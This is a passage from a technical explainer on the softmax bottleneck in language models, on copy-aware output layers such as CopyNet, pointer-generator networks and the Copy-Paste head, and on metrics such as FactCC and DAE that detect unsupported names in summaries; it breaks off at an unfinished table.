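| Family | 2.95 → 2.82 | 2.38 → 2.27 |

A fair choice between two single-token words has a perplexity of 2. Some perplexities are below 2 because longer names span several tokens, and the later tokens are easy to predict. For the three place relations, the mixture helped considerably more on opposite corners than on adjacent ones, as the theory predicts. For family words, which include the royal example, the improvements on the two kinds of corners were almost the same, 0.13 and 0.11. The mixture also helped on adjacent corners, where the parallelogram imposes no limit, so the geometry can't account for the whole gain.

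For the Paris sentence, GPT-2 with one softmax gave "Paris" a probability of 89.3%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%, so it ranked a country the speaker never mentioned above one the speaker did mention. Chang and McCallum's extended mixture, which they call multi-facet softmax, divided the probability more evenly between the two correct answers, giving "Paris" 54.4% and "Germany" 38.9%, but it also raised the unsupported "France" to 6.4%.

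Judging by these numbers, the parallelogram was also far from exact. "Paris" and "Germany" are opposite corners, as are "France" and "Berlin", and in an exact parallelogram the probabilities of each pair would have the same product. "Berlin" did not reach the top three, so it had at most 3.3%, and the product for "Paris" and "Germany" was at least about 20 times the product for "France" and "Berlin". If GPT-2 could keep that ratio with a balanced hidden state, it could give "Paris" and "Germany" about 41% each. Its lopsided answer therefore seems to come more from failing to learn the right hidden state than from a balanced answer being strictly impossible.

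Chang and McCallum also tested ordinary text, where some of the gains came from names. One article mentions "Dan Nexon, a Georgetown professor", and its next sentence begins with his surname. GPT-2 Medium's top three predictions for the first token were "He", "But" and "The". The multi-facet version ranked "Nex" first, with a probability of only 1.3%. In another text, a company called Elastic has just renamed some products, and the next word is "Elastic" again. The word was not among the smallest GPT-2's top three predictions, but the multi-facet version ranked it first, with a probability of 22%. These examples are hand-picked, and in both, the original model ranked common words above invented names.

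On a large sample of web text, multi-facet softmax lowered the smallest GPT-2's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.29. Chang and McCallum counted a context as ambiguous if the new layer's distribution had several separate peaks. Ambiguous contexts made up 10% of the total, and the improvement in them was about three times as large as in the rest. On Wikipedia, 6% of contexts were ambiguous, and the improvement in them was 4.6 times as large. This supports their account, but ambiguous contexts are uncommon, so they contributed only about a quarter of the total improvement on web text and slightly less on Wikipedia. Most of the improvement came from contexts where, by their account, the bottleneck should matter little.

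Parallelograms also help with prediction. A model can use the regular offset between a city and its state to complete a sentence saying that Miami is not in Wisconsin but in another state. On templates like this, a single softmax did slightly better than the mixture, with a perplexity of 2.50 against 2.59.

### The most likely token escapes the limit

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for any size of vocabulary. For example, suppose all the embeddings lie on a circle. A hidden state that points at one token gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability smoothly from an equal share towards 100%. In the royal example, the hidden state (−5, 5) gives "king" a probability of 98.7%, even though the embeddings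 form an exact parallelogram.

This result implies that the bottleneck need not affect greedy decoding, which uses only the top token. But it shows only what an output layer can do when embeddings are well placed. A trained model could still have a token whose embedding lies among those of other words, so that it never ranks first. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work that rarely found such problems in real language models.

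Many invented names therefore need another explanation. In the story about Zac Goldsmith, "Goldsmith" is the only correct surname after "Zac", and the softmax bottleneck doesn't prevent a model from giving it a probability of 99%. A model that writes "Goldwin" has probably failed to identify the right name or to produce the right hidden state.

The theory is almost as favourable when several names are plausible. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that an output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens, even if its embeddings are random. Their experiments on trained embeddings support this. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that, with well-chosen embeddings, a hidden state of h numbers can split nearly all the probability equally among any k tokens,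 as long as k is no more than h/2. A hidden state of two numbers is too small to do this for every pair of tokens, which is consistent with the royal example, but four numbers are enough. The smallest GPT-2 has 768, which is enough for any 384 tokens.

So the size of the hidden state can't explain why GPT-2 has trouble with two words, or with the five objects in the prompt that ends "I pick up the". The cause must be where training places the embeddings. Random embeddings in hundreds of dimensions almost never form a parallelogram, but training arranges related words in one because the regularity helps prediction in other contexts. Chang and McCallum's argument therefore holds only for particular groups of related words whose embeddings are close to linearly dependent. "Phone" may interfere with "keys" and "scissors" in this way, but we can't tell from the probabilities alone.

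Where the problem does occur, it matters most when the model samples. A summary of the Goldsmith story could reasonably begin with either Goldsmith or Sadiq Khan. If a politician missing from the article lies between them in the embedding space, a model that gives both names high probability will also raise the probability of the absent name. Greedy decoding can still choose a correct name, but sampling will sometimes pick the absent one.

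Limiting the sample to the most probable tokens doesn't reliably help. If "queen" ranks above "woman", any cutoff that keeps "woman" also keeps "queen". *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proposes using the output embeddings to identify tokens whose low probability could be due to the bottleneck. A sampler can then keep a good word and drop a worse one that ranks above it.

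The later *Copy-Paste Language Models* still describes the limit on which distributions the output layer can produce as a partial obstacle in practice. But Godey and Artzi put more weight on training in *Lost in Backpropagation*. They argue that the same narrow layer discards much of the signal a model needs to learn which hidden state to produce.

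## How do copy-aware output layers work?

An ordinary output layer scores each token by comparing one hidden state with the token's fixed embedding. A copy-aware layer scores tokens from the context differently. Pointer networks compare the hidden state with vectors computed from the context, while partitions keep the fixed embeddings but use a separate hidden state for context tokens.

The earliest pointer networks, from 2015, could output only items from their input. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the appeal with month names. If January and March are equally likely, ordinary attention may blend their vectors into one closest to February, just as blending "king" and "woman" may give a vector close to "queen". A pointer can't produce February unless the word is in the context.

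A language model must also produce words that are not in the context, so later designs combine a pointer with an ordinary output layer. Most of these designs date from the time of recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and often had a fixed vocabulary of whole words. Networks with a fixed vocabulary output an "unknown word" marker for any name outside it, and copying solved that problem. Current models can build any name from smaller tokens, so the remaining reason to use a copy-aware layer is the softmax bottleneck and its effects on training.

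### One softmax for copying and generating

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, introduced CopyNet for tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, where names and dates often have to be repeated exactly. An encoder reads the source and stores a hidden state h_i for each word x_i. A decoder then writes the output, with a hidden state h_t at each step. Every vocabulary word gets its usual score, and every source position gets a copy score:

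copy_i = tanh(W h_i) · h_t

W is a learned matrix, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. All the scores then go into one softmax:

p(v) = [exp(h_t · w_v) + Σ exp(copy_i)] / Z

The sum is over the source positions where the word v occurs, and Z is the total of the exponentials of all vocabulary and copy scores. A word can get probability from its vocabulary entry and from each place it occurs in the source. A word outside the vocabulary can still get probability from copying alone.

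CopyNet has no separate control over how much to copy, and Godey and Artzi point out that copying's share of the probability grows with the number of positions. Suppose the exponentials of the vocabulary scores add up to 100 and each position's copy score has an exponential of 1. Copying then gets half the probability with 100 positions and three quarters with 300, although no position has become a better match. Training has to offset this by adjusting the scores.

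CopyNet can also copy several words in a row, using a mechanism that Gu and colleagues call selective read. After the decoder copies a word, its next input includes the encoder's hidden state at that word's position in the source. That state contains information about the position, so the decoder can move on to the following word. In a test with artificial rules, one rule required the network to reproduce an arbitrary string of symbols twice. CopyNet got the whole output right 98.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a recurrent network with attention but no copying.

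### A gate between two distributions

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, separate the question of whether to copy from the question of what to copy. Their summariser already computes an attention weight a_i for each source word, and these weights add up to one. The pointer-generator network reuses them as the probabilities of copying each word. It then computes a gate, p_gen, from the current hidden state, the attention-weighted average of the source's hidden states and the embedding of the previous word. A sigmoid function keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The final probability is

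p(v) = p_gen × p_vocab(v) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ a_i

where the sum again covers the positions at which v occurs. The gate adds only 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million.

The sentence about the jester shows what the gate does. Suppose p_gen is 0.4, and the vocabulary softmax and the pointer give the probabilities below.

| Next word | Vocabulary softmax | Pointer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
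| king | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.4×0.30 + 0.6×0.5 = 0.42 |
| woman | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4×0.20 + 0.6×0.4 = 0.32 |
| queen | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4×0.30 = 0.12 |
| man | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4×0.20 = 0.08 |
| another context word | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6×0.1 = 0.06 |

The vocabulary probabilities fit an exact parallelogram, because the probability of "king" times that of "woman" equals the probability of "queen" times that of "man". In the mixture, the first product is 14 times the second, which no single hidden state could produce with those embeddings. Sampling from the mixture produces "queen" or "man" 20% of the time instead of 50%.

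However, "queen" still has a probability of 12%. The gate multiplies every vocabulary probability by the same factor, so it can't lower "queen" alone. A lower p_gen would reduce the probability of "queen" further, but it would also reduce that of any correct word missing from the context.

In See and colleagues' model, the average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training but was only 0.17 when the model generated summaries at test time. They think this is because the model receives the previous words of the reference summary during training, but only its own previous words at test time. p_gen was highest at the start of sentences, at the joins between copied fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short.

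Merity and colleagues had already built a gate into the pointer itself. Their pointer sentinel model, a recurrent language model, first turns the current hidden state into a query, q = tanh(W h_t + b). Without this step, the pointer would favour the most recent word, because a vector's product with itself tends to be large. The model then multiplies the query with the hidden state at each earlier position and with one extra learned vector, the sentinel. A softmax over all these scores gives each position a weight a_i and the sentinel a weight g, and

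p(v) = g × p_vocab(v) + Σ a_i

If the exponentials of the scores are 30 for "king", 24 for "woman", 6 for another context word and 40 for the sentinel, then g is 0.4 and the result is the same as in the table, but the model arrives at g differently. Merity and colleagues argue that a recurrent network's hidden state can't record every word in a window of several hundred, so a gate computed from it alone would often fail to reflect whether the needed word is there. The sentinel's score is normalized together with the scores of the words in the window, so those words affect the gate.

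All these designs add up the weights on every occurrence of a repeated word, which makes them easier to train. Merity and colleagues give the example of an article that contains both "President Obama discussed the economy" and "President Obama then flew to Prague". If the next word is "Obama", pointing to either occurrence counts as correct, so nobody has to label which one is relevant.

The gate usually has no labels either. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, argue that an inaccurate gate leads to false text, so they train the gate directly. One version of their method pushes p_gen towards 0 whenever the correct next word appears in the source, and towards 1 otherwise, so even "the" can count as a copied word. To avoid this, a second version pushes towards copying only when the word is also missing from the vocabulary, which would almost never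 happen with today's subword tokens.

### A cache of earlier predictions

A pointer usually represents a word by the hidden state at the word itself. A cache represents it by the state just before the word, from which the model predicted it. If the current state resembles an earlier one, the word that followed then may be right again now. Wan, Zhang and Bansal (2023), in *HISTALIGN*, use the formula

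p(v) ∝ exp(h_t · w_v) + Σ exp(h_t · m_i / √d)

where m_i is the stored state before word x_i, d is the length of the hidden state, and the sum covers the places where v came next. This has the same shape as CopyNet's formula, but it needs no new parameters, so anyone can add a cache to a finished model.

A cache added this way may have very little effect. Godey and Artzi tried one with a separate mixing weight on their own 1.7-billion-parameter models, and the best weight they found was at most 0.002, which practically switches the cache off. Wan and colleagues attribute the weakness of caches to poor alignment, meaning that the stored states most similar to the current one often did not precede a suitable word. In the jester's sentence, an existing model's cache ranked "to" and "jester" above "king" and "woman".

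HISTALIGN corrects this with a second training loss. For each word in the training text, it finds the stored states that preceded the same word earlier on. It then ranks the other stored states by how similar their next words are to the correct one. When the correct word is "housing", for example, the state before "accommodations" ranks above the state before "children". For each pair of a correct state i and an incorrect state j ranked below it, the loss is

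max(0, sim(h_t, m_j) − sim(h_t, m_i) + (j − i) × λ)

where sim is the scaled product used in the cache formula, and λ sets the size of the required gap. If "housing" is first, "accommodations" second and "children" tenth, and λ is 0.1, then the similarity to the "housing" state must exceed the other two by at least 0.1 and 0.9. Any shortfall adds to the loss. The full training objective is the usual next-word loss plus a weighted version of this one.

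To check the alignment, Wan and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 make predictions for ambiguous sentences like the jester's from the cache alone. The model placed the right words in its top two 59% of the time after training with HISTALIGN, compared with 0% after training with TRIME, an earlier method that includes the cache in the ordinary loss.

The ranking should also help when the exact word is not in the cache, because a similar word can take its place, as with "housing" and "accommodations". This may be a drawback for names, since the closest match to a missing politician's name is probably another politician's name.

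### Partitions of the vocabulary

Chang and colleagues asked how much of a pointer is necessary, and arrived at a simpler family of layers. These layers select a set of words S and score it with a separate hidden state:

logit(v) = f_S · e_v if v is in S

logit(v) = f_V · w_v otherwise

Here f_S and f_V are two linear projections of the model's last hidden state, and e_v is an embedding of word v. All the logits go into one ordinary softmax. The layers differ in which words are in S and where e_v comes from.

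The context partition puts every word from the context in S and keeps the usual embeddings, so e_v is the same as w_v. It does not use earlier hidden states. In the worked example, the vocabulary softmax gives "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" exponentials in the proportions 30, 30, 20 and 20. If the second projection raises "king" and "woman" to 90 each, they get 39% each, while "queen" falls to 13% and "man" to 9%. If it instead lowers "king" to 3 and "woman" to 2, they get about 5% and 4%, and "queen" and "man" get the rest.

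Chang and colleagues' combined layer has no gate, so it always rescores context words, but the new score can be lower than the old one. Godey and Artzi therefore aren't quite right to describe the layer as enforcing copying when possible.

Chang and colleagues also built a pointer into this framework. For each context word, they apply a linear layer to the hidden states at all the positions where the word occurs, then average the results. They use this average as e_v and call it a local embedding because it depends on the text. "King" and "woman" can therefore have similar embeddings in the jester's sentence and quite different ones elsewhere. Because of the averaging, a word that occurs ten times gets one score rather than the sum of ten copy weights.

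The reranker partition handles likely words that are not in the context. In "My favorite actor is Ryan", the next word could be "Reynolds" or "Gosling", and neither appears in the context. This partition takes the k words with the highest ordinary logits as its set S and rescores them. Choosing k is a compromise, because a small set may leave out a good word and a large one may include the interfering words. For GPT-2, Chang and colleagues use two sets, with k = 20 and k = 100.

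Summarisation models such as T5 and BART have an encoder for the source document and a decoder for the summary, so their context has two parts. The encoder partition gives source words their own hidden state, and the context partition handles words already in the summary. This distinction is useful because a summary often needs a name from the source but seldom needs to repeat it immediately.

Chang and colleagues combine these parts into one layer for GPT-2, called CPR (context, pointer, reranker), and one for T5 and BART, called CEPR, which adds the encoder. The table shows how each layer scores a word, and the first row that fits the word applies.

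| Where the word is | Logit in CPR | Logit in CEPR |
|---|---|---|
| In the text before the next word (for CEPR, the summary so far) | f_C · w_v + pointer score | f_C · w_v + pointer score |
| In the source document | no separate rule | f_E · w_v + encoder pointer score |
| Among the 20 most likely words | f_R1 · w_v | f_R1 · w_v |
| Among the 100 most likely words | f_R2 · w_v | f_V · w_v |
| Anywhere else | f_V · w_v | f_V · w_v |

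Each f is a different projection, and each pointer score is the product of another projection with the word's local embedding. The sum therefore combines similarity to the word's fixed embedding, which encodes what the model has learned about the word in general, with similarity to its local embedding, which encodes the word's role in this text.

In a summary of the Goldsmith story, for example, a common first name such as "Nigel" might be among the 20 most likely words but not in the source. CEPR would then use different hidden states to score "Nigel" and "Zac", so a high score for "Zac" would not necessarily raise the score for "Nigel". "Sadiq" would be in the same encoder partition as "Zac", and only the local embeddings could separate the two in a way that depends on the article.

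For GPT-2, Chang and colleagues usually also enlarge the input to the projections, a technique they call multiple input enhancement. The output layer receives a combination that includes the last three layers' hidden states at the last three positions, rather than the last hidden state alone. This lets the projections vary more independently, since otherwise they all depend on the same 768 numbers.

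### The Copy-Paste head

The Copy-Paste head of Godey and Artzi is a gated pointer for transformers that works beside the LM head. Like an ordinary attention head, it uses one learned matrix to turn the current hidden state into a query q_t and another to turn the hidden state at each context position into a key k_i. A softmax over k_i · q_t / √D, where D is the length of the hidden state, gives each position a weight. In the copy distribution, p_CP, each token's probability is the sum of the weights at the positions where it appears.

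The gate comes from the LM head. Godey and Artzi add a special copy token to the vocabulary, which the model never actually writes. Its probability, c, sets how far to open the pointer. The pointer also has a learned sink key that competes with the context positions, as Merity and colleagues' sentinel does. If the sink's share of the weight is s, then

λ = c × (1 − s)

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(v) + λ × p_CP(v)

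With c at 0.8 and s at 0.25, λ is 0.6, which gives the same mixture as in the earlier table. If no position matched well and s rose to 0.75, λ would fall to 0.2. The probabilities would then be 34% for "king", 24% each for "queen" and "woman", 16% for "man", and 2% for the other context word.

The copy token and the sink have similar roles, but the model computes c before it compares the query with any key, whereas s depends on that comparison. The sink helped most in models whose attention layers covered only a short stretch of text. It lowered perplexity by about 0.3 with a window of 32 tokens and made no difference with 512 tokens or more. In a 135-million-parameter model with full attention, c averaged 21% and the sink took 57% of that, so only about 9% of the final probability came from copying.

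Because the gate comes first, the model can often skip the pointer when it samples. It draws from the vocabulary plus the copy token, and runs the pointer only if it draws the copy token. If the pointer then selects the sink, the model draws again from the ordinary vocabulary. This procedure gives exactly the same probabilities as the full formula. Greedy decoding has a shortcut too. The pointer can't change the winner if

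(1 − c) × (p₁ − p₂) ≥ c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest vocabulary probabilities. When these are 0.5 and 0.3 and c is 0.1, the left side is 0.18, so the model can skip the pointer. CopyNet and the partitions offer no such shortcut, since they need the copy scores to compute any probability.

Godey and Artzi chose this gate more for convenience than performance. They trained 135-million-parameter models with three designs. With full attention, perplexity was 15.88 for a CopyNet-style softmax, 15.94 for a separate gate like See and colleagues', and 15.85 for Godey and Artzi's own design. These small differences suggest that the choice of gate matters little.

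### What the layers can't do

A pointer can't rule out a word that appears in the context. CopyNet, the cache and the gated mixtures all start from the vocabulary scores and add weight to context words. In a gated mixture, a context word's probability can fall when the pointer favors other words, but the ratio of its probability to that of any word outside the context never drops below the ratio in the vocabulary softmax.

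If the vocabulary softmax makes "tennis" as likely as "badminton" and "squash", as in the earlier list of racket sports, a pointer can't make "tennis" less likely than the other two, but a context partition can. The vocabulary softmax in a pointer model could in principle learn to avoid repeating "tennis" by itself, but it still has the limits that the copying component was supposed to fix.

Most pointers also copy only exact words. In *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note that a summary often changes the form of a source word, as when "closure" becomes "closes". Their pointer can edit the word by taking its embedding, adding a learned vector for the required change, and running a softmax over the whole vocabulary to find the edited word. Each source position needs its own softmax, so during training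 they consider only the 6 to 14 positions that best match the target word.

A summary normally needs to copy English names exactly. Editing could matter more in languages where names change form, and Chang and colleagues expect their own layers to help less in languages with more morphology. But an editing pointer loses a useful guarantee, that every word it outputs is in the source. Shen and colleagues base the method on regular steps between embeddings, such as the step from "man" to "king". The same geometry leads from "king" to "queen", so an edit could produce "queen" when the source contains only "king", which a plain pointer can't do.

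None of these layers checks whether a copied name is correct. If the hidden state misrepresents who won the nomination, the pointer may put most of its weight on "Khan", and an open gate will then make the error more likely. The same happens in a partition whose projection gives the wrong name a higher score. If the source doesn't contain the correct name, a pointer can at best leave the choice to the vocabulary softmax, which may still invent a name.

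Names that span several tokens are also difficult to copy. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying models left out part of a phrase or inserted an unrelated word in the middle. CopyNet's selective read directly addresses this problem. In a transformer, the attention layers below the output have to track the position in the phrase being copied.

### Adding a layer to a trained model

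A new layer with random weights would spoil a pretrained model's predictions, and training would first have to restore them. Chang and colleagues avoid this by making the new layer behave almost exactly like the old one at the start. They initialize the projections for the partitions as identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so every partition has the same hidden state as before and every word keeps its old logit. As training continues, the projections become different wherever separate hidden states improve the predictions.

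The pointer needs a different initialization because its score is added to the ordinary logit and should start at zero. Chang and colleagues initialize both projections in the pointer score to the identity matrix multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰, so the score is negligible at first. Their pointer-only version keeps the ordinary logit and adds the pointer score to it, because replacing the logit would start every context word with a logit of about zero.

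Such a small starting value may delay when the pointer becomes active. When Godey and Artzi trained a version of these layers from scratch, they started at 10⁻³ so that the pointer would become active within their training budget. Chang and colleagues had the advantage of starting from pretrained models. They trained the smallest GPT-2 for one more pass through the data and GPT-2 Medium for 0.4 of a pass, and found that the improvements changed little after the first tenth of a pass.

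A gated mixture can start by giving copying very little weight. Chang and colleagues sometimes had trouble training the pointer-generator in T5, so they set a constant inside the sigmoid to 3, which on its own makes p_gen about 95%. CopyNet was harder to add to GPT-2 because the exponentials of its copy scores often became too large to represent. A large negative constant prevented this, but perplexity was then much worse than with the other pointers, so they left CopyNet out of the GPT-2 experiments.

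### Time and memory

The table gives inference times in milliseconds, which Chang and colleagues measured on the same type of graphics card for all their models. The GPT-2 figures for the context partition and CPR include the time added by the enlarged input, about 3 milliseconds in the smallest GPT-2.

| Output layer | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | T5-Small | T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 82.9 | 207.8 | 30.1 | 102.4 |
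| Pointer sentinel | 94.1 | 218.3 | 37.6 | 112.0 |
| Pointer-generator | 106.0 | 237.8 | 43.4 | 117.7 |
| CopyNet | – | – | 37.0 | 110.3 |
| Context partition (with encoder partition in T5) | 94.8 | 222.7 | 34.0 | – |
| CPR (GPT-2) or CEPR (T5) | 119.9 | 249.9 | 38.4 | 115.3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 130.2 | 262.9 | – | – |

The context partition makes the smallest GPT-2 take 14% longer, and the full CPR layer makes it take 45% longer. In GPT-2 Medium, these figures fall to 7% and 20%, because the rest of the network takes up more of the total time. The added time also shrinks with model size in T5, where CEPR adds 28% to the small model and 13% to the base model. Chang and colleagues wrote the layers in ordinary PyTorch, a standard programming library, and expect specialised code to make them faster.

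They also tried a method that appends the 100 most likely words to the context and runs them through the network before scoring them again. It was at least ten times slower to train than CPR.

The Copy-Paste head adds much less overhead. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its two matrices and sink key add 0.5% to the parameters, and training runs at 97% of the usual speed. For models of 9 and 30 billion parameters, training speed differed by at most 1%, though Godey and Artzi built these only to measure time and memory and did not train them. Each new token takes 1.0% to 3.8% longer to generate. Processing the prompt takes no longer, so a whole request is only 0.8% to 1.7% slower.

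The head also stores one key for every token in the context. A transformer already stores such vectors for each layer, and the extra keys increase that memory by 2.1% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2% in the 9-billion-parameter one. Shorter keys could reduce the increase, since keys of 64 numbers worked about as well as keys of 2,048 in the 135-million-parameter model.

These percentages don't show that the Copy-Paste head inherently adds less computing time than CPR, because Godey and Artzi used larger models, newer hardware and code written specially for the copy calculation. The time this calculation takes doesn't grow with the number of layers in the network, so it is a smaller share of the total in a deeper model. The same is presumably true of the partitions.

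## How are unsupported names and facts measured?

Checking summaries by hand is slow, and people often disagree. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) tried to collect judgments from crowd workers but found the answers too inconsistent to use. Researchers who compare many systems therefore rely mostly on automatic measures. The simplest check whether each name appears in the source text. Others use a trained classifier to judge whole sentences or parts of them.

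### Looking up the names

Entity precision, which Nan and colleagues used to measure the effect of filtering XSum, is the share of a summary's names that appear in the source. It accepts a name of several words if any part matches, so it misses the clearest copying error in the Goldsmith story. "Zac Goldwin" counts as supported because "Zac" is in the article, and "Nigel Goldsmith" counts because "Goldsmith" is. Nan and colleagues checked the method by hand on ten reference summaries and found no mistakes. But those summaries were written by journalists, who seldom get part of a name wrong, so the check was unlikely to reveal this problem.

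Entity precision also doesn't measure what the summary says about a name. Nan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave wrong relations between real names to future work. A system can raise its score by using fewer names, so they also report the share of the reference's names that a summary includes.

Chang and colleagues use a related measure for text completion. They take ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and apply it to proper nouns only. One version compares the generated text with the context, and another compares it with the real continuation, the text that actually came next in the Wikipedia article. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the generated proper nouns that match) with recall (the share of the other text's proper nouns that the model produced):

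F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A higher overlap with the context doesn't necessarily mean fewer invented names, because the score includes recall. Suppose the context contains four one-word names. One model writes one of them and invents another, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/4 and its F1 is 0.33. A second model writes three of the four and invents two, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67. The second model's F1 is twice as high, although it invented twice as many names. The comparison with the real continuation penalises any reasonable name that the Wikipedia article didn't use next.

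In open-ended text, a name can be correct without appearing in the prompt. Lee, Ping and colleagues therefore check names against Wikipedia in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). Their prompts come from a fact-checking dataset that links each statement to a Wikipedia article. They first set aside continuations that state no facts, such as opinions and small talk. The named-entity error is then the share of names in a continuation that don't appear in the linked article, with the same lenient rule for partial matches.

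The tested models ranged from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. With nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, the error fell from 63.7% in the smallest model to 33.3% in the largest. Greedy decoding lowered these figures to 48.6% and 20.9%, but the smallest model then often got stuck repeating itself.

To validate the measure, Lee and colleagues had people check 200 continuations against Wikipedia. The correlation between named-entity error and factuality was −0.77 when one of the researchers did the checking, but −0.46 when they used the majority vote of that researcher and two crowd workers. The measure is clearly related to factuality, but the absolute rate is hard to interpret because a true name counts as an error if the one linked article doesn't mention it. Lee and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share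 of continuations that a sentence from Wikipedia fully supports. It was only 11.8% for the 530-billion-parameter model, whose named-entity error was 33.3%.

On their labelled BART summaries, Cao and colleagues found that checking whether a name appears in the source was 93% accurate at detecting unsupported names but only 81% accurate at detecting false ones. Calling every name true would have been slightly more accurate at the second task, because about 85% of the names they used were true.

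Cao and colleagues' classifier adds two probabilities to the lookup. One comes from a model given the rest of the summary but not the source, and the other from a model given both. If the source hardly raises a name's probability, the name is more likely to be false. The classifier was 91% accurate at judging whether names were true. However, Cao and colleagues left out names that were in the source but misused, so the result doesn't cover errors like the swapped "Sadiq Khan".

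### How FactCC works

Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, a classifier that judges a whole sentence against the whole source document. Training it requires many consistent and inconsistent sentences, which would be expensive to label by hand, so they generated the examples from CNN/DailyMail news articles.

The procedure starts with a random sentence from an article, which is consistent with that article by definition. Machine translation into another language and back produces a paraphrase, which also counts as consistent. Simple rules then alter both the sentence and its paraphrase to make inconsistent versions. The table shows fragments of Kryściński and colleagues' examples.

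| Change | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | three city officials | three municipal officials | Consistent |
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | Inconsistent |

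The program also sometimes deletes or repeats a random word to prepare the classifier for clumsy machine-written text. This produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train BERT, an early transformer from Google with 110 million parameters. Given the article and a sentence together, the trained model outputs the probability that the sentence is consistent with the article.

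FactCC's name swap always takes the new name from the same article. "Bordeaux", for example, is the wrong name for the coach but appears in the text. FactCC therefore trains on many errors that misuse a name from the article, like "Sadiq Khan has won the Conservative nomination", but on none that invent a name, like "party spokesman Martin Hale". It may still learn to reject a name that is missing from the article, but the rules produce no examples of this.

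For the test set, Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from ten summarisation systems and labelled 503 of them themselves. Most of the machine-written sentences are consistent, so a classifier can have high plain accuracy without detecting any inconsistency. If 90 sentences out of 100 are consistent, a classifier that approves everything is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent sentences and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so the same classifier scores 50%.

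FactCC's balanced accuracy was 72.7%. The same BERT model trained on MNLI, a general dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 51.4%. On XSum summaries, FactCC fell to 54.1%, below the MNLI version's 59.9%. Kryściński and colleagues had expected this because their rules never combine information from several sentences, as XSum summaries often do. They read through the mistakes and found that FactCC failed on heavily reworded claims, especially when the support was spread over distant parts of the article. It also missed errors in the order of events and in what a pronoun refers to.

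### From one sentence to a system's score

Researchers score a summarisation system by running FactCC on all its summaries and reporting the share judged consistent, as in *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020). But *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes FactCC's output as a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more consistent. Averaging such scores can give a very different result. If FactCC gives every sentence a 0.6 probability of being consistent, the share judged consistent is 100% but the average is 0.6.

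A FactCC score also depends on whether it counts sentences or whole summaries. Suppose each summary has three sentences and FactCC approves each sentence with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The share of approved sentences is then 90%, but the share of summaries with no rejected sentence is about 73%. FactCC scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same trained classifier, the same unit and the same method of combining results into a score.

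### Checking one grammatical link at a time

A single wrong name in a long sentence is easy to overlook. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) introduces dependency-arc entailment (DAE), which checks the sentence in smaller pieces. A parser first breaks the sentence into dependency arcs, which are links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. A transformer then encodes the source and the summary together, and a classifier predicts whether the source supports the relation in each arc.

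In "Sadiq Khan will step down next year", the arcs link "step" with "Khan", "will", "down" and "year", "Khan" with "Sadiq", and "year" with "next". If the source says that the current mayor will step down and that Khan is only a candidate, the link between "step" and "Khan" is false and the other five are correct. The original method averages the arc scores, so a perfect classifier would give this sentence 5/6, or 0.83. In later work, Goyal and Durrett reject a summary if even one arc fails, so this sentence would be rejected.

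The training labels again come from a program. Goyal and Durrett had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each sentence and assumed that new arcs in the lowest-ranked versions were wrong. The labels matched Goyal and Durrett's own judgments 82% of the time. They then tested DAE on 373 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. DAE scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 83.9% for people. FactCC scored 70% on Kryściński and colleagues' version of this test.

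DAE has some trouble with rewording too. Goyal and Durrett found that it is better at detecting added text and swapped subjects than at recognising legitimate synonyms. On paraphrases, it also tended to approve any arc that appeared in the input. It can't detect missing information either, so a fragment such as "In the morning" gets a high score if the source contains those words.

### One summary under each measure

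Take the short version of the Goldsmith story again: Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, his main rival is likely to be Sadiq Khan, and the current mayor will step down next year. Here is an invented summary with one name in each sentence:

"Zac Goldsmith has won the nomination. Sadiq Khan will step down next year. Party spokesman Martin Hale announced the result. The current mayor is Boris Johnson."

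The source supports the first sentence. The second puts a name from the source in the wrong place, the third invents a name, and the fourth adds a correct name that is not in the source. The table shows which names each measure accepts. For FactCC and DAE, it shows what a perfect classifier would accept, since the real ones make mistakes.

| Measure | Goldsmith | Khan (swapped) | Hale (invented) | Johnson (true but absent) | Score |
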